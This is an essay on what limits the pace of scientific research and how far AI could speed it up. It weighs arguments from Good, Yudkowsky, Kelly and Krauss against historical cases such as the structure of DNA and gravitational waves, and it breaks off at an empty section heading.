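# What limits scientific progress, and how far AI could speed it up

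## The question and why forecasts turn on it

The speed of scientific research depends on the people who think about a problem, the instruments, materials and data they can test their ideas with, and the institutions that pay for the work, check it and put it to use. Economists and scientists disagree about which of these holds progress back. The disagreement now matters in practice because artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do a good deal of the thinking. Forecasts of the effect on science differ widely. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites two of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu considers large changes to the process of science unlikely within ten years, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of biology into five or ten.

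Suppose an AI system produces a hundred good hypotheses in a day, and a laboratory needs a month to test each one. Testing them all one at a time would take more than eight years. Someone impressed by how quickly the system works will say that having the ideas was the hard part, and that a system this good will soon pick out which ones to test first. Others, more concerned about the testing time, will answer that the laboratory already had more ideas than it could test.

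Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a feature in *Nature*, tells the story of Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One evening in July 2026, she gave Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating scientific hypotheses, a question about MYC, a protein that is out of control in most cancers and has resisted decades of attempts to attack it. By morning the system had gone through more than 700 papers, drawn up 108 strategies and rejected 107. The remaining strategy was to glue together the clusters of proteins that switch the gene on, until the DNA becomes unreadable, instead of dissolving them, which was the reverse of her laboratory's thinking. When Pertl ran the same request weeks later with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate added, Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

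This is a single secondhand anecdote, and it can be interpreted in two ways. The test may be expensive because of how cells work, in which case no amount of thought will lower its cost. Or a better reasoner might have found a cheap test that this one missed. Much of the argument about AI and science is over which interpretation is usually right.

### The steps of research

Researchers often return to earlier steps, but dividing research into steps makes it easier to track. Some steps are mainly cognitive labour, the thinking part of research: reading, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing, proving and writing. Others need contact with the physical world or the consent of people outside the team.

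| Step | Cognitive labour | Physical world | Other people's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Yes | No | Often: funders and employers decide what they pay for |
| Reading | Yes | No | Only for restricted data |
| Forming a hypothesis | Yes | No | No |
| Designing a test | Yes | Partly: the design must suit real instruments and materials | Seldom |
| Running the test | Some, above all when it fails | Yes, outside mathematics and software | Often: safety and ethics reviews, time on shared instruments |
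| Analysing the result | Yes | No | No |
| Checking it | Yes | Yes, if someone repeats the experiment | Partly: outsiders must agree to spend the time |
| Getting it accepted and used | Some | Sometimes: trials, manufacture | Yes: reviewers, regulators, users |

The columns are less distinct than they look in a table. Designing a test can mean choosing a known procedure or inventing one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats invention as a separate and harder task, which requires deriving an observable difference between rival hypotheses and then, if no existing procedure would reveal it, devising a new intervention or measurement. Current systems mostly recombine procedures from their documentation or training data. Running a test also requires thinking. When an experiment fails, someone must work out whether the hypothesis is false or the reagent was bad. *Compressing the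 Validation Bottleneck* (2026) points out that even in a self-driving laboratory, where robots repeat experiments and measurements, a human still decides whether a proposed design is feasible and would be informative.

The last column is easy to overlook because the people in it mostly read and decide, which looks like more cognitive labour. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) describes peer review, authorship rules and grant evaluation as ways of managing the scarce attention of qualified people. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that if AI helps researchers write papers faster than reviewers can read them, the review process deteriorates even though its visible activity continues. An AI system could do some of that reading, but a funder, an ethics board or a drug regulator has to give consent and answer for it afterwards.

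Fields also differ in how much of the table applies to them. In pure mathematics, the physical column is nearly empty. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where researchers can check a candidate solution at negligible cost and often immediately, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The month in the opening case is therefore optimistic, since a month of real lab work often ends without a clear answer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far each can reduce the cost of validation (finding out whether a proposed result is true), and that formal and theoretical fields will probably lead at first.

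### What sets the pace

A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the speed of a whole process, so improving the others helps little. If a laboratory can design ten experiments a week but run only one, designing twenty would only lengthen the queue. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, can be used to calculate how small the gains from such improvements are.

Some models of research have no bottlenecks in this strict sense. Agrawal and colleagues model the productivity of science as the product of four factors: productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. Doubling any factor therefore doubles the total, even if another, such as testing, is low. Gains in such a model eventually stop because some factors have a ceiling. The first, for example, is the probability that a team comes up with a question in a given period, which cannot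 exceed one.

The speed of research can be measured by latency or throughput. Latency is the time from asking a question to having its answer, and throughput is the number of questions a laboratory answers per year. If each experiment is a cell culture that occupies an incubator for a month, a laboratory with one incubator answers twelve questions a year. A second incubator doubles its throughput to twenty-four, but a biologist who starts an experiment at the beginning of March still waits until April for the result. If her question used to wait for a free incubator, the second one shortens that wait, but the cells still take a month to grow. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, the company behind Co-Scientist, acknowledges that automation in robotic laboratories "cannot rush nature's clock".

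Latency matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If each takes a month, ten in a row take ten months, no matter how many incubators the laboratory has. A rich laboratory could try to shorten this by running every possible experiment at once. But if each experiment has two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment, the laboratory would have to run 1,023 experiments instead of ten, and someone would have to specify all of them before seeing any results.

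The other distinction is between inputs that are complements and inputs that are substitutes. Two inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other, like a telescope and someone able to interpret its images. They are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as an accurate simulation of airflow can make up for fewer hours in a wind tunnel. Most pairs lie somewhere in between, and economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to measure where.

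Thought and experiment can substitute for each other up to a point. If exactly one of the hundred hypotheses discussed earlier is true, testing them one after another takes about fifty months on average. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining candidates, seven months is enough. No plan that relies on yes-or-no results can guarantee the answer in fewer than seven tests, unless existing measurements already distinguish between some of the hypotheses. People who are optimistic about AI place much of their hope in that exception. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) says that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with rival hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, and so make the next experiment more informative.

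Google DeepMind reports a small example of AI helping to choose which drugs to test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might work against liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates, and the company's AI system, Co-Scientist, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of the system's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to prove much, and the account comes from the system's maker. Still, if thought does replace some experiments, it will often do so by reducing the number of tests wasted on the wrong drug, though each test will take as long as before.

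### Past, present and a world of cheap thinking

People who argue about the limits of science often conflate three questions: what limited it in the past, what limits it now, and what would limit it if thinking became abundant. The answers can differ, because a laboratory that is short of good ideas today may run short of incubators once it has plenty of ideas. The past is also hard to interpret. Hiring a scientist has usually added both thinking and physical work, so nobody can tell from the number of scientists alone which of the two made the difference.

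A story from Google DeepMind shows how easily the questions are confused. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team took most of a decade to work out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, which within two days returned five explanations and ranked his team's own, still unpublished, first. Google DeepMind concludes that the insight would have saved the team years. That may be true, but Penadés could recognise the top-ranked answer as right because his team had done the experiments, and the team would still have had to do many of them if it had started with the idea. We cannot tell whether finding the idea or proving it was the bottleneck without knowing how much of the decade each took.

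People close to Google's Co-Scientist system differ on what currently limits science. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, Buntz (2025) reports that Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on the Co-Scientist team, thinks the constraint is beginning to move from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. According to Google DeepMind's essay, laboratory work sets the pace for much of science. These views are more compatible than they seem, because choosing experiments well matters so much only while few can be run. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that few AI discoveries have yet been confirmed experimentally. That does not settle where the limit lies, since one would expect the same result if testing is the bottleneck or if most of the ideas are not very good.

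In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (October 2026), DeBardeleben asks what would limit science if AI did nearly every scientific task possible on a computer better, faster and cheaper than people. He leaves aside whether or when that will happen. He calls his answer the "scarcity inversion". As reasoning becomes abundant, four other things become the scarce ones: the selection of questions worth pursuing, physical access to experiments and observations, validation, and institutional choice, by which he means somebody with the authority to act on a result and to answer for it.

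He imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents generate ten thousand candidate compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but the instrument's schedule has room for only two. If the agents had generated a million candidates, the instrument would still have measured only two, though quite possibly better ones.

DeBardeleben himself raises the obvious objection that selecting and validating are reasoning too, so capable agents ought to make them much easier, along with everything else. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority of an institution. The reply is sound, but it shows only that some measurements are indispensable, and the inversion also depends on how many. If abundant reasoning cut the necessary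 experiments from a hundred to seven, instruments would be much less scarce. The supply of instruments could also grow as they become easier to design. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where specimens and protocols are standard, and least where science depends on unique observations, field campaigns or very large facilities. He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, and laboratories of that kind become more important if he is right.

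DeBardeleben agrees that the physical limit no longer applies when the whole research loop runs inside a computer. His example is a public table that lists the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of two rules (how many links each point may have, and how many steps may separate any two points). Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced 192 records across 80 of the 126 combinations. He warns that the table's earlier history is incomplete and that the burst of new records does not prove AI caused it. Even in mathematics, later stages can delay the work. After OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model that October, formalising, reviewing and correcting them became the slow part.

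There are four broad, competing answers to what limits scientific progress. The first is intelligence. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that scientists are the most important input into science and that AI removes the cap on their number. The second is experiments, instruments and data, which take time and money however clever the scientist is. The third is institutions, and Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* calls the bottleneck more organisational than technological. The fourth is that all of these limit progress together, so easing one soon exposes a shortage in another. Agrawal and colleagues come close to this view.

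A forecaster who believes the first answer can estimate the future pace of discovery roughly from the supply of AI labour. One who believes any of the others has to ask how fast the number of laboratories, clinical trials and reviewers can grow, because until it does, much of the extra thinking will have to wait to be tested or reviewed.

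## The case that intelligence is the limit

People who think intelligence is the limit accept that research needs laboratories, money and time. But they argue that somebody has to invent the instruments, choose the experiments and design the institutions, so better thinking would ease those limits too. On this view, experiments are scarce largely because people are slow to work out which ones to run and how to run them.

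### Good's last invention

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the classic statement of this view. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted an "explosive development in science", with medicine making giant strides every month.

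He believed that a machine with an exceptional mind would cost little more to build than one with an ordinary mind. The main problem, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more than that, but one with the potential of a baby Newton, or better, would add only a small percentage to the cost.

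The best-known version of this argument appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outperforms any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

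Good's dates were wrong, but his argument could still hold. In 1962 he guessed that such a machine would arrive in 1978, and he later thought it would probably arrive within the twentieth century. His argument explains how machines might get better at designing machines, but it gives little reason to expect that medicine would then advance every month. An editor of the 1962 volume noticed this and added a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

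### Apes and geniuses

One argument that intelligence limits science comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, points out that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same gross anatomy. Humans have been to the Moon, while no other species does any science, even though chimpanzees had the same planet to study, including its ores and night sky.

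People's brains differ little from one another, yet people differ a great deal in what they discover. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who produced far more than twice the average scientific output with a brain nowhere near twice the average size. Brain size explains little of this difference, since it correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3. Yudkowsky concludes that other differences between brains can matter enormously.

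An obvious objection is that humans reached the Moon by combining the work of many people. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and they talk and write, so each generation starts from what the last one knew. The more these advantages explain the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements, the less of it individual intelligence explains. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge. If so, nobody can get the same gain by crossing it again. Human history gives this objection a good deal of support, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and did nothing we would call science for nearly all of that time.

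Yudkowsky raises the objection himself and gives two replies. The first is that knowledge accumulates only among minds that can understand it. Even if skills could be copied directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. The second is that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for accumulating knowledge. They pass it on through speech and years of schooling, and the printing press still brought large gains long after people had learned to write. Minds that could copy knowledge directly might gain much more. He admits this is uncertain, because going from no accumulation to a little may have been worth more than all later improvements combined.

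The replies show that culture alone could not have set humans apart from apes. But if brains and culture each needed the other, we cannot use the comparison with apes to work out how much of the difference came from brains, and so we cannot use it to predict what a better brain would add now.

A harder objection is that the argument shows intelligence is necessary, but not that more of it would be enough. A chimpanzee would learn nothing from a telescope, but it does not follow that an astronomer twice as clever as today's would learn twice as much from the same one.

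Yudkowsky's evidence that more intelligence would help comes partly from evolution. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, brains could have shrunk as they became more efficient, saving energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy. But this argument concerns survival and reproduction rather than scientific discovery. It also stops at the human level, and Yudkowsky says that it gives almost no numbers. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than ours.

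Comparisons between scientists are more relevant, because colleagues share a culture and often the same equipment. But von Neumann is a weak example, because he worked mostly in mathematics, theoretical physics and computing, where thinking is clearly a large part of the job. Individual output can also exaggerate how much one person speeds up science. Charles Darwin gets most of the credit for natural selection, but Alfred Russel Wallace worked it out independently, so the theory would have appeared soon even without Darwin.

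Another difficulty is that Yudkowsky (2008), in *Einstein's Speed*, guesses that at least six thousand people alive have the raw ability to be an Einstein. If so, raw ability is not very scarce, and something else keeps most of them from doing comparable work. He partly blames modern science for not training anyone to reason well from scanty evidence. The "intelligence" in his argument therefore has to include good method as well as talent.

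### How thinking can save waiting

To answer the objection properly, Yudkowsky has to show that better thinking can partly substitute for experiments. He illustrates this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), about a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a code, sending one bit a second. Over about six weeks they send some four million bits, which form a single picture. The next picture comes ten years later. Between pictures, physicists work out the space that the pictures show and the laws of motion in it. The senders turn out to be rather dim beings who are running this world as a simulation, and whose own time passes far more slowly. By the time they have worked out how to teach the simulated people the word "rock", those people have inferred much of the senders' physics.

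On average, a bit of evidence can at most halve the number of hypotheses, as a well-chosen yes-or-no test does. Seven such tests are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a hundred, and twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one from about a million. Even a small photograph holds far more than twenty bits. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein, who arrived at general relativity with very little new data, fell far short of using his observations efficiently.

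He acknowledges that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. This matters more than the story suggests. Millions of bits about the stars will not reveal whether a new drug damages the liver. Even in the story, two rival theories remain after ten years of brilliant work on the first picture. The second picture refutes one, and the third forces a major change to the other.

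In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky also cautions that reasoning from little evidence is hard, and that the people remembered for it are those who succeeded. He tells readers never to forget the famous cases where armchair reasoning failed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this waiting in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the question *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes. The whole trip is only two and a half times faster because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

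But they argue that a good enough thinker, unlike the shopper, can also shorten the part that remains, and they list six ways to do it. A company might want a paint that protects a sea wall for twenty years. The obvious experiment is to paint a wall and wait.

- The answer may already be in old data. Harbour authorities have inspected painted walls for decades, and someone who analysed their records well might find that one type of paint outlasts the rest.
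- There may be a faster test that is about as reliable. Strong ultraviolet light and salt spray can do in months some of the damage that weather does in years.
- Many weak tests can run side by side. Ten thousand painted chips, each checked roughly by a cheap camera, might be as informative as a few walls that an engineer examines closely.
- One experiment can test several things at once, if someone is able to untangle the results. A chemist can vary seven ingredients across eight panels and work out the effect of each, as long as the ingredients do not interact much.
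- Better apparatus can speed up the experiment. A sensor that detects the first broken chemical bonds would reveal wear long before anyone could see it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a bolder example. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI might order one bacterium that carries the genes to make them all.
- Sometimes one can build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. If the company does not know whether salt or sunlight does the damage, it can apply a coat against each. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the builders of the first GPS satellites did much the same, programming in one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

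Good records or a double coat can remove the wait, the lamp and the sensor shorten it, and the chips and panels let the company ask more questions during the same wait.

Most of them also depend on slow experiments that somebody has already done. The company can trust three months under the lamp only if it knows they predict twenty years by the sea, and the surest way to find out is to compare the panels with walls that have stood that long. If the lamp is misleading, the results from ten thousand chips under it will all be wrong in the same way. Building for every possibility works for paint, but a doctor cannot give one patient both a high and a low dose of the same drug.

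Yudkowsky and Soares offer practical evidence by comparing software with space probes. Programmers can test changes easily, so they test constantly. Engineers who get only one launch think for much longer beforehand, and they equip the probe with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth to try new ideas. So people substitute thought for experiments when experiments are expensive. But the engineers still have to launch the probe, because the measurements they want do not exist yet.

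Yudkowsky and Soares write "often" about finding the answer in old data and "sometimes" about the other five. They do not estimate how often, which a forecaster needs to know. Their list is a good argument against treating today's waiting times as fixed, but it gives no reason to expect any particular reduction.

### Speed, numbers and copies

AI could also help without being smarter than the best scientists, if it thought faster or were far more numerous. Yudkowsky argues that speed matters because discoveries build on one another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity, for example. Adding researchers does little to shorten such a sequence, but faster researchers would spend less time thinking between one discovery and the next. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, which limits how many mental steps a person can take in sequence,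 whereas Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary 2013 processor could perform about a billion sequential operations a second.

He judges what limits a field by whether its equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, and he infers that researchers limit them more than instruments do. Particle physicists and astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute on their big machines. He says that doubling the speed at which astronomers think would mostly leave them more frustrated about telescope time.

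The test is less decisive than it looks, because the cells in a biology laboratory's incubators go on growing after everyone has gone home.

Yudkowsky expects that a fast AI would work on whatever was slowing it down, such as slow instruments. Humans think slowly, so they have had little reason to build very fast ones. He also gives the counterargument that building equipment takes longer than rewriting a program. He concludes that an AI might spend a great deal of its own time waiting, but that the wait might not seem long to us.

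Yudkowsky suggested that if protein structure prediction proved to be solvable by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built molecule by molecule, would probably follow very soon. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, began predicting many protein structures about as accurately as experiments could determine them. No such nanotechnology has followed. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is not the general superintelligence he had in mind, and it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades collecting. But it does suggest that getting from prediction to working machines takes longer than he expected.

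The argument from numbers depends mostly on copying. Training a scientist takes more than twenty years, most of it spent learning what other people already know. An AI system can learn something once and pass it to every copy. Good recognized this in 1962, writing that machines could communicate well enough to act as one, while human committees rely on slow speech.

Yudkowsky uses a chess game to illustrate how much a group loses by having to share ideas through speech. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played on the internet against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov still won, in 62 moves over four months. If one member could have copied her understanding of a position into everyone else's head, the team might have beaten him. But Kasparov had been reading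 the team's discussions during the game, which makes it much weaker evidence, and Yudkowsky added a correction after learning this.

A thousand copies of one mind may all overlook the same thing. Yudkowsky himself believes adding scientists has done remarkably little to speed up science. If that is because discoveries must come one after another, adding AI systems will also help less than hoped. He thinks bureaucracy and other human failings are more likely causes, though he adds that the sociology of science is not his field.

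### Late ideas

Some discoveries arrive long after the equipment and data they need, which suggests that experiments and instruments don't always set the pace. Yudkowsky mentions in passing that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them. There are clearer cases in which everything needed for a discovery was available but nobody had the idea.

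One example is the discovery of the laws of heredity. The English horticulturist Thomas Andrew Knight published the results of crossing peas in 1799. In 1824 another grower, John Goss, reported that when he crossed peas with seeds of different colours, one colour vanished in the first generation and came back in the next. Neither man worked out the proportions, but Gregor Mendel did. In 1866 he reported that the lost trait returned in about a quarter of the plants, and he inferred that parents pass on traits in separate units. His main equipment was a garden, which earlier growers also had.

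The other example is the stethoscope. In 1816 the French physician René Laennec rolled some paper into a tube, put one end against a patient's chest and heard the heart more clearly than he ever had with his bare ear. Doctors had been putting their ears to chests since antiquity, and Europe had had paper for centuries. This case is especially useful to people who think intelligence is the limit, because doctors had lacked an instrument, and they had lacked it because no one had thought of it.

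Two cases cannot show how common this is. People remember late ideas because they look simple afterwards, and nobody keeps a list of the ideas that came as soon as they could. It is also unclear whether a lack of intelligence caused the delays. Knight and Goss may have been clever enough to find Mendel's ratio but had no reason to look for it, since growers mostly wanted better peas. An AI that looked for such patterns everywhere might still have found it decades sooner. Somebody would then have had to grow the peas, which took Mendel eight years, and biologists would have had to take notice of the result, which most did not do until 1900.

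## The case that instruments, experiments and data are the limit

Doctors could not have worked out by thinking alone what they learned from the stethoscope, though it may have come late because nobody had thought of it. By 1819 Laennec had matched the sounds he heard through it to the damage he found at autopsy, and doctors could begin to tell several chest diseases apart in living patients. People who think instruments, experiments and data limit science see this as typical. In their view, researchers discover what their equipment lets them detect, and a cleverer researcher with the same equipment soon runs out of things to find.

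### Tools before theories

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale University, thought his colleagues gave theories too much credit. In *Of Sealing Wax and String* (1984), he argued that big changes in science often start with a new laboratory technique, which people try on whatever is to hand, and that the theories come later. The electric battery is a good example. Alessandro Volta announced it in 1800, after a long argument about why frogs' legs twitch. By 1808 Humphry Davy had used batteries to isolate potassium, sodium and four other metals from substances that chemists had been unable to break down.

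The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar claim in a talk that Rickard excerpts. He counted seven scientific revolutions in the past five hundred years that began with a new concept, and about twenty that began with a new tool. The seven were quantum mechanics and the revolutions linked to Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud. His main examples of new tools were Galileo's telescope and X-ray diffraction, which was used to find the structure of DNA. He said a new concept explains old things in new ways, while a new tool lets people discover new things that then need explaining.

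Dyson blamed the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is mostly about concepts, for leading a generation to overlook tools. Dyson did not list his twenty revolutions in the talk or give a rule for deciding what counts as one. He later took a more moderate view in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (Dyson, 2012). He held that Kuhn's account suited the first half of the twentieth century and that the historian Peter Galison's account, which puts instruments first, suited the second half. He thought science needed both.

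The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar replied to Dyson in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, suggesting that tools matter most in the most complicated subjects. Physicists can derive a good deal from a few laws, whereas chemists soon have to approximate. He wrote in 2012 that predicting how a simple molecule would pack into a crystal was still far harder than growing the crystal by trial and error. Prediction has since improved greatly, most famously with AlphaFold, but the measured structures AlphaFold learned from were expensive. Google DeepMind (2024) says that measuring one structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000. If Jogalekar is right, extra reasoning should achieve more in physics than in biology, where many people hope AI will help most.

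### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, applied the argument to superhuman AI in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking about them cleverly enough. He was answering a scenario in which a new AI works out how to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories that make them, and two days later has the parts of a tiny machine. Kelly imagines such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

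He argues that an AI could not discover how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because nobody has yet collected the data that would explain it. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years, and an AI cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. It could run a fast simulation of the cell, but someone would have to check the simulation against real cells, which is slow for the same reason.

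Kelly goes too far when he also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. JADE, a particle detector in Hamburg, stopped running in 1986, but more than ten years later physicists used better theory to make new measurements of the strong nuclear force from its data. They did still need data from a collider.

Kelly hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly. He makes a good argument against expecting instant results, but we can't tell from it whether biologists could fit fifty years of work into ten, as Amodei expects. To judge that, we would need to know how many of those fifty years researchers spend waiting for unavoidable experiments.

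### Counting discoveries

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tried to settle the role of tools with data. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 major discoveries: all 533 that had won a Nobel Prize in the sciences or economics by 2022, and 228 more from seven books about the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. He used the main publication on each discovery to record whether the discoverers had used observation, run an experiment and tested a hypothesis, and which methods and instruments they had used.

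Krauss reports that 23% of the discoveries since 1900 involved no experiment and 6% no observation. All of these discoveries required "sophisticated" methods or instruments, meaning tools that extend people's senses or their ability to think. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) also looks at whether a new tool set off a discovery. He counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool was recent and the discoverers were the first to apply it to their problem. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces more than 350 fields to a new method or tool and concludes that new fields open about as fast as people create new tools.

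The finding that every discovery needed a sophisticated method is weaker than it sounds, because Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as methods. John Nash's concept of equilibrium in games and Roger Penrose's proof about black holes both meet the definition, though neither man needed a laboratory. Discoverers used statistical methods in 62% of all cases. When researchers lack a mathematical method, they need more thinking, which AI might supply. To learn anything about the limits on AI, one would have to separate the discoveries that needed physical instruments from those that needed only mathematics.

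The 23% is also easy to misread. Krauss counts the structure of DNA as a discovery made without an experiment, because James Watson and Francis Crick worked from X-ray images that Rosalind Franklin had made. A more useful figure for forecasting would be the share of discoveries that somebody could have made from data that already existed. That share is probably above 6%, since Einstein explained the photoelectric effect using other people's measurements, but we can't calculate it from Krauss's categories.

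Prize-winning discoveries are also a selected sample. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the committees usually don't reward a theory until someone has confirmed it. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964 and received the prize in 2013, a year after physicists at a collider found it. If the particle had existed but been too heavy for any collider to produce, he probably would not have received the prize.

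Krauss mostly compares great discoveries with one another, so we cannot tell whether researchers with new tools succeed more often than researchers without them. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) look at ordinary research in *The rise of methods-driven science*. They trained a program to recognise, from titles and abstracts, papers that introduce a method, and ran it on about 3.1 million papers. The share of such papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Over the whole period, it was between 30% and 40% at every level of citation, from the most cited 1% to the least cited. They take this to mean that methods are fundamental to all research, but we would see the same pattern if introducing a method did little to make a paper important.

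A simpler weakness of the study of fields is that about a quarter of its fields are themselves techniques, such as X-ray crystallography and laser physics, so it is unsurprising that they began with a technique.

None of this explains away the finding that 94% of the 761 discoveries drew on observation. Krauss makes a good case that scientists seldom get far without data, but a much weaker case that new tools determine how fast science advances.

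### The structure of DNA

Two well-known episodes show how hard it is to separate the tool from the thinking. The first began in Munich in 1912, when the theoretical physicist Max von Laue reasoned that if X-rays were very short waves, the regular rows of atoms in a crystal should scatter them into a pattern. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping put a crystal between an X-ray tube and a photographic plate and found the pattern. By 1913 William Bragg and his son Lawrence had worked out how to calculate the positions of atoms from it, starting with simple crystals such as table salt.

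DNA was much harder, because it forms fibres instead of neat crystals. In 1938 Florence Bell and William Astbury took blurred X-ray photographs of it at Leeds and worked out from them that its flat parts, the bases, lie about a third of a nanometre apart. Few biologists cared, since most thought genes were made of protein. They began to take DNA more seriously after 1944, when Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that it could carry inherited traits from one bacterium to another.

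In 1952 Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling, at King's College London, took a much clearer photograph by controlling the humidity of the fibre. Its cross-shaped pattern is typical of a helix, and the spacing implied ten bases in each full turn. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had used chromatography to separate and measure the four kinds of base. He found about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine. In early 1953 Watson and Crick, who had seen results from King's without Franklin's knowledge, built a model that explained these results. It had two chains, with adenine always opposite thymine and guanine opposite cytosine.

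Linus Pauling, perhaps the best chemist alive at working out structures, published his own model that February. He had only older and poorer photographs, and his three-chain model was wrong. Better data clearly mattered more here than talent. But Franklin had her photograph for months without finding the base pairs, so a better reasoner at King's might have finished sooner. That would have saved perhaps a year, whereas researchers had spent much of the previous forty years learning to take and interpret such photographs.

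### Gravitational waves

In the other episode, the theory came first. In 1916 Einstein predicted that accelerating masses send out ripples that stretch and squeeze space as they pass. Physicists first detected one on 14 September 2015, with the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States. People often say that physicists had to wait a century for an instrument that could detect these ripples.

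For the first forty years, though, physicists could not agree whether the waves were real or just a quirk of the mathematics. Einstein himself briefly decided in 1936 that they did not exist. Richard Feynman helped settle the matter at a conference in 1957 by imagining beads that slide along a rod with a little friction. A passing wave would move the beads and the friction would warm the rod, so the wave must carry energy.

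Joseph Weber then built detectors out of large aluminium cylinders. In 1969 he announced that he had found the waves, but nobody could reproduce his result. In 1972 Rainer Weiss of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out a more promising design in detail. A laser beam splits in two, and each half travels along a separate arm and back. If a wave has stretched one arm and squeezed the other, the two halves return slightly out of step. Weiss also calculated the main kinds of noise that could hide the signal.

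LIGO's funding was approved in 1990. The first version ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing. Its builders then fitted much more sensitive equipment. According to Krauss, the rebuilt detectors could measure a change of a ten-thousandth of a proton's width in the distance between their mirrors.

Of the 99 years, physicists took about 41 to agree that there was something to detect, another 15 to arrive at a detailed design, 18 to develop it and win approval, and 25 to build, run and rebuild the instrument. Better thinking could have shortened the first 56 years a good deal. Even the wait for lasers, first built in 1960, was partly due to a lack of ideas, since Einstein had described the physical process behind them in 1917. The last 25 years would have been much harder to shorten, because engineers had to build the detectors to find out how quiet they were.

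### Discoveries made more than once

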